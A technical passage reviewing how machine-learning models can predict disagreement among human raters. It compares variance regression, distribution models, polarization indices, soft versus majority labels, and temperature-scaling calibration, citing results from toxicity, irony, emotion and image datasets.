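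The distribution models also have an upper limit on the variance they can predict. No distribution on a scale from 0 to 4 has a variance above 4, but the unbiased variance of the ratings 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 is 4.8. On a three-level scale from 0 to 2, the limit is 1, but the ratings of four people who split evenly between 0 and 2 have an unbiased variance of 1.33. Variance regression can predict values above these limits.

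### Disagreement within items and differences between them

Suppose a set of comments look identical to a model, and raters unanimously gave half of them a 0 and the other half a 2. A distribution model minimizes its loss by predicting 50% for level 0 and 50% for level 2, so its predicted variance is 1. A variance regression model predicts 0, because its target is 0 for every comment. If the goal is to predict how much raters disagree about a given comment, 0 is right, since they agreed on every comment in the set.

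The *law of total variance* explains the difference. If Y is a rating of a randomly chosen comment from the set,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | comment)] + Var(E[Y | comment])

Variance regression learns the first term on the right, the average disagreement within comments. A distribution model learns the total, which also includes the second term, the variance of the comments' mean ratings. In this example, the disagreement within comments is 0 and the variance between their means is 1.

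A less extreme set gives the same kind of error. If raters split evenly between 0 and 1 on half the comments and between 1 and 2 on the other half, every comment has a variance of 0.25. The best predicted distribution for the set is [0.25, 0.5, 0.25], which has a variance of 0.5, twice the real disagreement.

Applying this argument to Zhang and Çöltekin's results is a deduction that their paper does not make or test. It fits their observation that predictions for unanimous items stay above zero, particularly for distribution models. A simpler possible cause is that softmax never outputs an exact zero, and small probabilities far from the mean add up. A model that gives 96% to level 0 and 1% to each of the other four toxicity levels predicts a variance of 0.29. Variance regression can also stay above zero on unanimous items if it can't distinguish them from contested ones.

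Testing the deduction would need at least two ratings per item. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a patient will need a cast. For some scans, the model predicts 50%. These scans could all be ambiguous, or half could clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. Both cases produce equal numbers of "yes" and "no" if only one doctor labels each scan. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

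The same idea gives a test for ordinal ratings:

1. Find held-out items for which the distribution model makes nearly the same prediction.
2. Pick two ratings of each item at random, and compute half their squared difference.
3. Average these values. The result is an unbiased estimate of the disagreement within items.
4. Compare it with the variance of the predicted distribution.

In the set of comments rated unanimously 0 or 2, every pair matches, so the average is 0 and the gap from the predicted variance is 1. If instead the raters of every comment split evenly between 0 and 2, half of the pairs would differ by two levels. Half the squared difference would be 2 for those pairs and 0 for the rest, so the average would be 1 and there would be no gap. Zhang and Çöltekin kept only items with at least three ratings, so they could run this test without collecting more data. If they found no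 gap, the total-variance argument could not explain the results. A badly calibrated model would also produce a gap, so they should first check that the pooled ratings of the selected items match the predicted distribution.

A developer could also train a model to predict pairs of ratings. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), the model predicts one response to an item after receiving another. A first rating of 0 would make a second 0 certain for the unanimous comments, but the first rating would not change the prediction for comments with evenly split raters. The size of this change therefore indicates how much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the model has not learned about the item.

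Training several models and comparing their predictions may not solve the problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) applies the law of total variance to a collection of possible models, with the caveat that variance treats ordinal levels as numbers. The average variance of the models' predicted distributions measures the disagreement in the data, and the variance of their predicted means measures uncertainty about the model. But if nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two halves of the set, well-trained models will all predict 50% for each end of the scale. Because the models agree, the calculation would wrongly attribute all the variance to disagreement between raters.

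### Evidence from medical images

In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of the total-variance argument. They wanted to identify patients whose doctors were likely to disagree. Their model receives only an image, but doctors may also know the patient's age, symptoms and medical history. Patients with similar images can therefore receive different diagnostic grades even when each patient's doctors agree. They show that predicting the variance directly is then unbiased, while the variance of a predicted distribution is too high on average. The excess is the variance of the mean grade among patients whose images look the same to the model.

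The comparison used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Most images had one to three grades. The models had to separate images whose grades had high variance from those with low variance. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-variance image above a randomly chosen low-variance one, so guessing gives 50%. The model that predicted the distribution of grades scored 70.6%. A model with the same kind of network that predicted variance directly scored 72.9%, and refinements raised this to 74.8%.

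The team then tested both kinds of model on images that specialists had discussed until they agreed on a grade. The models ranked the images by how far individual doctors' grades were from the agreed one. The direct models' rankings were about as accurate as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the distribution models' rankings were about as accurate as one based on four.

These results favour direct prediction, but they don't isolate the reason for its advantage. The direct models were trained on the same task used in the test, classifying images as high or low variance, while the distribution models were not. Raghu and colleagues also found an advantage for direct prediction where their theorem doesn't apply. They blurred ordinary images and generated noisier labels for blurrier ones, so the image contained everything relevant to the amount of noise. On photographs of house numbers,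 direct prediction scored 88.0%, compared with 75.8% for deriving the variance from a predicted distribution.

Text ratings differ from this medical example because raters usually receive the same text as the model. The encoder can still lose information when it turns the text into numbers, as Zhang and Çöltekin acknowledge. If the total-variance argument explains part of their results, a better encoder should narrow the gap between the two approaches, because fewer distinct items would have similar encodings.

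The better estimate depends on the decision. The predicted distribution is more useful to an operator who must decide immediately whether to remove a comment, because it shows that the rating could be a 0 or a 2. A predicted variance of 0 doesn't indicate which rating the raters would agree on. If the operator can ask a human first, predicting the variance directly also helps, because a single rating is enough when all raters would agree but not when they would split evenly.

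### The Opposition Index

A variance estimate, however accurate, can't show whether raters form two camps. The ratings 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and the ratings 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, for instance, have the same mean and variance. Zhang and Çöltekin propose the *Opposition Index* to separate such cases:

Opposition Index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end. On the toxicity scale, levels 0 and 1 count as low, level 2 as middle, and levels 3 and 4 as high. On the three-level scales, each group contains one level.

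The ratings 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 have an index of 2 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.0625, because one of the eight is low, one is high and six are in the middle. The ratings 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 have the maximum index, 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, because half are low and half are high.

In the offensive-language data, a joke about Donald Trump, fake news and April Fools' Day received three ratings of "not offensive" and three of "offensive", so its index is 1. Another comment, which objected to men using insulting names for their girlfriends, received three ratings of "not offensive" and two of "offensive", so its index is 0.8. Zhang and Çöltekin think some raters reacted to the words this comment quoted and others to the point it was making.

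The index doesn't depend on where ratings fall within each camp. Ratings of 0, 0, 4, 4 and ratings of 1, 1, 3, 3 both score 1, although the camps are twice as far apart in the first set. Five raters can't split evenly, so an item with five ratings can score at most 0.8. Most toxicity items have five ratings. Comparing index values between datasets with different numbers of raters could therefore be misleading.

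*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses a different measure of polarization, the *normalized distance from unimodality* (nDFU). A distribution with a single peak never rises as one moves away from that peak. nDFU is the largest rise from one level to the next, moving away from the main peak, divided by that peak's height. It is 0.17 and 1 for the two sets of eight ratings, which ranks them in the same order as the Opposition Index does.

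| Ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 | Opposition Index | nDFU |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.64 | 0 |

The last two rows show where the Opposition Index and nDFU differ. Ratings of 0, 0, 2 and 2 have two peaks but none at the high end, while ratings spread evenly over the scale include both ends but have no separate peaks. A developer looking for conflicts over whether a text is toxic at all may prefer the Opposition Index. nDFU is better at finding groups of raters who differ by degree, but with only five ratings, a chance gap between levels can create a second peak.

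Zhang and Çöltekin's models separated items with no opposition from items with a moderate amount, but failed on the most divided ones, predicting about 0.4 when the observed index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin give three possible reasons: the training data contain few such items, a few careless raters can inflate the index, and the division may come from the raters' politics, experiences or reading of the guidelines, which aren't evident from the text.

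Mixing items can also make a predicted index too high or too low. For the set of comments that raters unanimously gave a 0 or a 2 on a three-level scale, a distribution model predicts an index of 1, although every comment's true index is 0. If raters instead unanimously gave half of the comments a 1 and split evenly between 0 and 2 on the other half, the true indices are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The best distribution for that whole set is [0.25, 0.5, 0.25], which has an index of only 0.25. This second kind of mixing could contribute to the low predictions for divided items, but nobody has measured how common it is in these datasets.

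### Spread in sentence similarity and emotion ratings

Researchers in other fields have also tried to predict spread by starting from a mean and adding a width. In *Beyond Averages*, Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025) used 7,890 sentence pairs that crowd workers had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. One model learned the average rating, and they turned its prediction into a distribution by placing a bell curve around it, cut off at the ends of the scale. The other model learned from the individual ratings, with a loss that penalizes probability more heavily the further it lies from the rating. They then adjusted how concentrated this model's predictions were.

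They measured errors with an earth mover's distance (EMD) that uses distances between ratings estimated from the rating data instead of equal steps. For comparison, they included a model trained on STS-B, a benchmark for the same task that gives only the average score for each pair.

| Model | Average EMD | EMD on the most contested third |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on STS-B | 0.0335 | 0.0493 |
| Average rating plus bell curve | 0.0311 | 0.0481 |
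| Individual ratings, before adjustment | 0.0342 | 0.0564 |
| Individual ratings, after adjustment | 0.0296 | 0.0486 |

The adjusted model did best overall, but the bell curve was slightly better on the most contested pairs. Neither result shows that a model can predict disagreement from the sentences alone, because Benito-Santos and Ghajari used each test pair's most common rating and level of disagreement to set the width of the bell curve and adjust the other model. They acknowledge that this information is unavailable for new sentences, and suggest training another model to predict the level of disagreement or using one setting for all pairs.

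The distance-based loss, *ordinal log-loss*, may explain why the second model was poor before adjustment. For each level, it adds −ln(1 − qₖ) multiplied by a power of the level's distance from the rating. This loss isn't proper. If half of the raters choose 0 and half choose 2 on a three-level scale with equal steps, the expected loss with the paper's power of 1.5 is lowest at about [0.26, 0.48, 0.26]. The model would give nearly half of the probability to a level that nobody chose, because that level is close to both of the chosen ones, and it would predict a variance of 0.52 instead of 1. Adjusting the concentration couldn't fully correct this, because the middle level's probability would never fall below that of the other two.

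Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, predicted how people rate emotion in recordings of conversations. Their networks output two numbers for each three-second window, the mean and the standard deviation of the ratings. A formula then converts these into a *Beta distribution*, a family of smooth curves on the interval from 0 to 1. For a mean μ and variance σ², the parameters are

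φ = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1, α = μφ, β = (1 − μ)φ

This method combines direct prediction with a distribution. The network learns the spread within each window as a separate target, so it avoids counting differences between similar windows as disagreement. But the method assumes that ratings follow a Beta distribution. After rescaling from 0–4 to 0–1, the two sets of eight ratings above both have μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.0625, so both give α = β = 1.5. That curve has a single peak in the middle, where no rater in the evenly split set placed a rating. Pinitas and Maglogiannis note that Beta distributions can have one peak or a U shape but can't represent more complicated patterns.

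The spread was usually harder to predict than the mean. The researchers measured accuracy with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and penalizes errors of scale as well as of ranking. In RECOLA, a dataset with six raters, the best values for how pleasant an emotion seemed were 0.54 for the mean and 0.28 for the standard deviation. For how intense it seemed, they were 0.24 and 0.07. In SEWA, which has three raters, the values for the mean and standard deviation were proportionally closer, at 0.78 and 0.57 for pleasantness and 0.80 and 0.65 for intensity.

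Pinitas and Maglogiannis also report that their predicted curves closely match the raters' distributions. However, they compared the predictions with Beta curves fitted to the raters' mean and variance, so the comparison can't show whether the ratings themselves follow a Beta distribution.

### Asking a language model how much people will disagree

All of these models learned from items with several ratings, but a general-purpose language model could estimate the disagreement without such training. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses, with every rating reduced to yes or no. Asking a model directly what share of raters would say "yes" worked much better than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers, with a higher correlation between predicted and human variance in 95% of comparisons.

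Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers. The reasoning models' predicted shares were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, but in only 18% on items with strongly divided raters. They think that training on problems with one right answer may make a model overlook legitimate disagreement. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

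A language model's uncertainty about its own score is a poor estimate of how much human raters disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a model's probabilities over the five possible scores with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2. The two were weakly correlated for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity.

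## Soft labels against majority labels: measured gains, and how much calibration recovers

Zhang and Çöltekin compared several ways of predicting disagreement, but none of their models learned from majority labels. When other researchers compared soft labels with majority labels, models trained on soft labels usually came closer to the raters' distribution, and their accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. However, a majority-trained model can make up most of the difference through *calibration*, which uses held-out data to adjust the model's output probabilities without retraining it.

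### Direct comparisons

Singh and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on the same items, one on majority labels and the other on the full distributions. A large pretrained network turned each text or image into a list of numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on those numbers. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind of label, then trained each classifier ten times.

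| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does a statement follow from a text?) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard subset (what is in a photograph?) | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

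Training on soft labels instead of majority labels significantly reduced KL divergence from the raters' distribution on all three datasets, but between two thirds and seven eighths of the original divergence remained. The 32% average reduction given in the paper's abstract is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone; the average of the three is about 20%. Accuracy rose significantly only on ChaosNLI.

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 training methods on six datasets. These cover hate speech about Brexit, offensive tweets, misogyny in Arabic, natural language inference (ChaosNLI), moral sentiment and the legal problems of people seeking free advice. The team fine-tuned language models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

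Two of the simplest methods, soft-label cross-entropy and *repeated labelling*, did best. Repeated labelling enters each item once for every rating, with that rating as a hard label. Each method clearly beat majority voting in 68 of 78 comparisons, where a comparison is one dataset, one language model and one performance measure. More elaborate methods, such as weighting items by how reliable their raters seem, generally did worse. One method, which counted only the rating to which the model already assigned the highest probability, did worse than majority voting on both the Arabic data and ChaosNLI.

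Soft-label cross-entropy and repeated labelling each failed to beat majority voting in ten comparisons. Of these 20 failures, 15 were on accuracy or macro-F1 measured against the majority label, and a model can do well on those metrics by predicting only the most common answer. The results for Llama are less certain because the team used default training settings for it to save computation.

Three of the other methods used an evaluation measure as the training loss. One is *soft accuracy*, the part of the label distribution that a model predicts correctly, calculated by adding up the smaller of the predicted and true shares for each level. For the target [0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0] and the output [0.204, 0.554, 0.204, 0.028, 0.010], soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.554 + 0.2 = 0.954. In 23 of 26 comparisons, soft-label cross-entropy and repeated labelling did at least as well on a measure as the method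 trained on it.

The mathematics of absolute error suggests why. One minus the soft accuracy is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares. On a yes-or-no question, this equals the absolute EMD, which favours the median of the observed shares. Training on it can therefore teach a model to ignore a minority when each item has few raters. On the Brexit data, which have six raters per text, a small model trained on soft accuracy predicted a share of 0 for every test text. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data, which fits this explanation because the median share is 0 if most texts have no votes for hate speech.

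The team also used *Jensen–Shannon divergence* as a loss, which compares both distributions with their average. It isn't a proper loss for small samples either. If 10% of raters would say "yes" and each item has one rating, a prediction of about 0.2% minimizes the expected loss.

*Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (ICML 2026) makes a similar case for Likert scales. It attributes part of the miscalibration on subjective tasks to averaging the ratings or cutting the scale into a few classes, which changes what the model learns to predict. According to the paper, training on the distribution of ratings brings predictions closer to human judgments, keeps predictive performance competitive and greatly reduces the need for calibration afterwards.

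### One label at a time or the whole distribution

Soft-label cross-entropy and repeated labelling minimise the same average loss, so any difference between their results must come from how training proceeds. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) studied this in *Same Target, Different Basins* on the 10,000 photographs of CIFAR-10H, with a network trained from scratch.

Soft labels were compared with two methods that give the model one hard label at a time. *Stochastic label sampling* draws a new label for each image from that image's label distribution before every pass through the data. *Multipass* goes through the image's actual votes in a fixed random order, one vote per pass. Neither method enlarges the training set, whereas repeated labelling makes the ChaosNLI training set 100 times larger.

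The table gives results for models trained on the full set of votes. The last column shows how well the *entropy* of a model's predictions ranks the images by how much raters disagreed. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It is zero if all the probability is on one class and highest if every class has the same probability.

| Training target | KL divergence | Accuracy | Rank correlation of entropy |
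|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.575 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.473 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Soft labels | 0.356 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Newly sampled label on each pass | 0.352 | 87.0% | 0.39 |

Soft labels and sampled labels gave practically the same results, and multipass did not differ significantly from sampling. A developer with many ratings per item can therefore use whichever is easiest to implement. (With few ratings, the hard-label methods did slightly better, but no single difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.)

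Sampled labels can lose most of their advantage over majority labels if they aren't redrawn during training. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each label for 50 passes, the loss against the raters' distribution rose from 0.50 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for majority voting. A network can memorise a label it sees that often.

The two kinds of training reached different solutions. Sampled labels led to a flatter basin, meaning that the loss changed less when the network's weights changed. This made no measurable difference to how well the predictions matched the raters, but the flatness may help explain why Kurniawan and colleagues got better results from repeated labelling than from soft labels when they fine-tuned Llama on ChaosNLI and the Brexit data. They suggest instead that large models benefit from training on one rating at a time because it leaves them more flexibility.

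### Corrected labels and soft labels

Some comparisons overstate the value of soft labels. When researchers ask several people to relabel an old dataset, the new ratings show where people disagree, but they also correct mistakes in the original labels. A model trained on the new distributions may be more accurate than one trained on the original labels solely because of these corrections. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving both the majority labels and the soft labels from the same ratings.

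Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two effects separately. They recruited 480 people to relabel images of digits, with an average of six per image. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

Some images came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its labels record which digit the writer meant, so a digit's label may be 7 even if most people see a 1. The other images came from Ambiguous-MNIST, where a generative model blended two digits and a classifier supplied the label. The most common human answer differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

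The team trained each of three small networks separately on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels, and tested them against the new majority labels. The table gives the range of accuracy gains across the three networks, in percentage points.

| Test images | Gain from corrected labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raters agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
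| MNIST, raters disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous, raters agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous, raters disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels made little difference on MNIST, whose original labels were mostly right, but accounted for most of the gain on the ambiguous images that raters agreed about. Anyone comparing only the original labels with the soft labels would have credited that whole gain to the soft labels. But soft labels also improved accuracy in every row, although many of the gains on MNIST were no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

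Soft labels had a larger effect on the predicted distributions. For the most accurate of the three networks, KL divergence on the MNIST images that raters disagreed about fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. On the images that raters agreed about, it stayed at about 0.18. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that results from small networks on digits may not hold for natural images or language.

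### Temperature scaling

All of these comparisons used majority-trained models without any calibration. Such models are often overconfident, and developers have a cheap way to correct this. *Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the predicted distribution, and one below 1 concentrates it. The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out items, without changing the model itself.

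The raw scores in the worked example were 1, 2, 1, −1 and −2, which gave the prediction [0.204, 0.554, 0.204, 0.028, 0.010]. If training on majority labels had tripled each score, the prediction would be [0.045, 0.909, 0.045, 0.000, 0.000], and a temperature of 3 would restore the original. This is close to the error that Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts, since in their model majority voting inflates all the raw scores by a common factor.

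### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

Developers normally use majority labels for the held-out items too. Calibrating on those labels corrects some of the overconfidence but leaves the part that comes from majority voting.

Suppose a model has perfectly learned to predict the majority vote of five raters, as in the earlier example of severe texts. The table compares its output with the share of the rater population who would say "yes", and shows how a temperature of 2 changes that output.

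| Raters who would say "yes" | Output of the majority-trained model | Output with a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% |
| 40% | 32% | 41% |

In this idealised case, a single temperature almost completely reverses the effect of the vote. But a developer who fitted the temperature to majority labels would get 1, because the model already predicts those labels with the right probability. To get 2, the developer has to fit the temperature to the individual ratings or their distribution.

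Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove under simplifying assumptions that fitting the temperature to majority labels sets it too low whenever a model is more confident in the majority answer than the share of raters who chose it. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset of three clusters of points. Raters always agree on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. They trained a small network on majority labels and then fitted its temperature to majority labels too. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident.

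*Expected calibration error* groups items by how confident the model is in its top answer, then compares the average confidence in each group with how often the answer matches the label. A temperature of 0.62 reduced this error from 3.3% to 1.1% when the label was the majority vote, but increased it from 6.3% to 9.6% when the label was the answer of a randomly chosen rater. A developer who checked the model only against majority labels would therefore have thought that calibration had worked.

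On real data, a temperature fitted to majority labels reduced the error, but by less than was possible. For a network on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 on majority labels and 3.18 on the raters' distributions. The table gives results for this network and for a language model on ChaosNLI, with errors measured against randomly chosen raters. The *Brier score* is the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed shares, so a larger reduction is better.

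| Calibration | CIFAR-10H: error | CIFAR-10H: reduction in Brier score | ChaosNLI: error | ChaosNLI: reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – | 27.8% | – |
| Temperature, fitted to majority labels | 4.3% | 0.008 | 10.6% | 0.113 |
| Temperature, fitted to distributions | 1.5% | 0.010 | 3.2% | 0.130 |
| Larger adjustment, fitted to distributions | 1.3% | 0.011 | 2.6% | 0.140 |

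Majority labels gave about three quarters of the total improvement in Brier score on CIFAR-10H and four fifths on ChaosNLI, although they look like a poor basis for calibration when judged by expected calibration error. The two measures differ because calibration error measures only whether the model's confidence is right on average. A model that predicted the average distribution for every item would have almost no calibration error, even though its predictions would not distinguish one item from another. The Brier score compares the prediction with the distribution for each item, so it better measures how much of the raters' disagreement a model has captured.

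### Calibration compared with retraining

Bisharat and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of soft labels remains after calibration. They trained models to grade the severity of the cyberbullying comments in their Instagram corpus, where all five raters agreed on only 4.1% of comments. Each model received a comment and the five comments before it. They tested the models on comment threads held out from training.

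They first compared 11 systems by macro-F1 against the majority label, and the five best scored between 0.68 and 0.70. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.685 and an otherwise identical one trained on distributions scored 0.696, but their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155. The second model's predictions were therefore much closer to the raters' distributions, which macro-F1 did not show.

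The team then improved the majority-trained model step by step. No model could reach a Brier score of 0, because five votes are a small sample of what raters think. The team estimated from simulations that even a model that exactly predicted the opinions of the whole rater population would score 0.069. The last column shows how much of the reduction from 0.294 to 0.069 each version achieved.

| Version of the model | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
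|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a larger adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a larger adjustment fitted to distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on distributions, with the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

The larger adjustment has 12 parameters. It computes each severity level's new score from the model's outputs for all three levels, so it can correct a model that confuses particular levels with each other.

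Calibration on the distributions reduced the Brier score by 0.150, and retraining reduced it by another 0.007. Calibration therefore accounted for about 95% of the total improvement. The gain from retraining was small but statistically reliable (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.010).

The measured gain from soft labels depends heavily on whether the models are calibrated. Training on distributions reduces the Brier score by 47% when neither model is calibrated, but by only 5% when both are. A calibrated majority-trained model (0.144) also scores better than an uncalibrated model trained on distributions (0.155). Singh and colleagues, Kurniawan and colleagues, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did not compare against a calibrated majority-trained model, so calibration may achieve some of the gains they report without retraining.

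These figures support the ICML paper's claim that training on distributions greatly reduces the need for calibration. Calibration improved the majority-trained model by 0.150 and the distribution-trained model by only 0.018. But 0.018 is still more than the 0.007 that retraining added to a calibrated model, so developers who train on distributions should also calibrate.

Bisharat and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets. EPIC has yes-or-no ratings of irony, and ConvAbuse has five-level ratings of abuse towards chatbots. The table shows the share of the gap closed in each case.

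| Dataset | Temperature, fitted to majority labels | Larger adjustment, fitted to distributions | Training on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| EPIC | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| ConvAbuse | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The paper states that temperature scaling recovers most of the closable gap on all three datasets, but on ConvAbuse it recovered only 27%, though this was most of the improvement that any method achieved there. The larger adjustment did worse than a single temperature on ConvAbuse, perhaps because such an adjustment needs 30 parameters for five levels and can overfit. Training on distributions gave the best result on every dataset, by three to five percentage points.

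For a developer already using a model trained on majority labels, calibration is the obvious first step. It requires individual ratings only for a held-out set, and one randomly chosen rating per item can be enough. A developer who has the individual ratings and is about to train a model has little reason to use majority labels, because soft labels require no more computation and usually give slightly better predictions.

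Retraining may not help with the most harmful content, though. On the 487 comments with the majority label "severe", the model trained on majority labels did slightly better than the one trained on full distributions in six of ten test rounds, with both models calibrated. The two models disagreed on the most likely level for 19% of all comments, but on whether a comment was severe for only 2%. They differed mostly over "mild" and "moderate".

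### What one temperature cannot do

Temperature scaling can't change how a model ranks the levels by probability. If a model gives "mild" a higher probability than "severe" for a comment, it will do so at any temperature, even if more raters chose "severe".

A high temperature also moves probability to every unlikely level, including levels that no rater would choose. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 changes the output from [0.204, 0.554, 0.204, 0.028, 0.010] to [0.236, 0.389, 0.236, 0.087, 0.053]. The probability of "extremely toxic" rises from 1% to 5%, although no rater chose that level.

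Temperature scaling also can't add information about which items divide people. Two comments with the same raw scores get the same prediction after calibration, even if raters agreed on one and split over the other. On a yes-or-no question, changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which a model ranks items from most to least divided.

Majority labels contain some information about how divided raters are. When opinion is divided, the vote goes one way for some comments and the other way for similar ones, so a model trained on majority labels learns to be less certain about them. Soft labels provide this information directly, so one might expect them to produce a better ranking.

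Evidence is mixed on whether training on soft labels makes a model's uncertainty better match disagreement among raters. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's soft labels raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters' from 0.29 to 0.39. Singh and colleagues found increases from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on their CIFAR-10H subset. But in the Instagram corpus, the correlation between a model's confidence and rater disagreement was about 0.12 in magnitude with either majority or soft labels, and calibrating the model trained on soft labels raised it only to 0.14. When Bisharat and colleagues used a model's entropy to identify contested comments, it scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5.

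The number of raters may explain part of the difference. ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H have about 50 to 100 ratings per item, while five ratings are a very noisy measure of how divided opinion is. That noise would keep the correlation low even for a good model. A short Instagram comment may also contain few clues about whether people will disagree over how severe it is.

Knowing which comments divide raters may also add little when a platform chooses comments for human review. Bisharat and colleagues simulated a platform that sends 30% of comments to human moderators and lets the model decide the rest. When they chose the comments by the model's confidence, the model matched the majority label on 77.0% of those it kept. Combining its confidence with the raters' actual disagreement, which a real platform wouldn't know, raised this to only 77.2%. But the simulation treated every mismatch as equally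 bad, so it doesn't show whether the information would help a platform that considers missing a harmful comment much worse than flagging a harmless one.

*Label smoothing* has a similar limitation to a single temperature, although developers apply it during training. It takes a fixed amount of probability, often 10%, from the majority label and divides it equally among the other levels. On a five-level scale, a majority label of 1 becomes [0.025, 0.9, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025]. The target is the same whether all five raters chose level 1 or only three did, and "extremely toxic" receives as much probability as the levels next to the majority.

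In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, label smoothing reduced KL divergence nearly half as much as soft labels did. That reduction can't come from information about individual images, because smoothing softened every label by the same amount. The correlation with rater disagreement fell from 0.29 to 0.21, below that of ordinary majority labels. This makes sense, since smoothing trains a model to be equally confident about every image.

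In the Instagram corpus, label smoothing reduced the Brier score only from 0.294 to 0.271. A variant called SORD, which puts more of the probability on levels close to the majority label, reduced it to 0.167 without using any information on how raters split. After calibration on the distributions, both scored 0.143, and the model trained on plain majority labels scored about the same. Only the models trained on distributions did better, which suggests their small remaining advantage came from the raters' votes and not just from softer targets.

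Tao and colleagues use smoothing for calibration instead of training, for developers who have only majority labels. Their method takes the average probability that the model gives to answers other than the majority answer, spreads that amount equally over all levels in every held-out label, and fits the temperature to the smoothed labels. It reduced calibration error from 4.3% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10H and from 10.6% to 4.2% on ChaosNLI, close to what individual ratings achieved. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset they tested, the reduction ranged from 9% to 77%. Such variation isn't surprising, since the probability a model gives to other answers need not match, on average, how much people disagree.

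### Women's and men's ratings

A model that predicts the overall distribution better may still fit some groups of raters worse than others. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on EPIC, which records each rater's gender. Women and men called about the same share of texts ironic (30% and 32%), but the majority label among women differed from that among men on 26% of texts. If a text has only a few raters of each gender, some of these differences will be due to chance.

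The team compared each model's predictions separately with the distributions of women's and men's ratings. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.318 | 0.283 |
| Trained on majority labels, then calibrated | 0.249 | 0.212 |
| Trained on distributions | 0.244 | 0.205 |

Women and men both gained, and again most of the gain came from calibration. Training on distributions added a small but significant improvement for both groups. The gap between the groups stayed just under 0.04 with every method.

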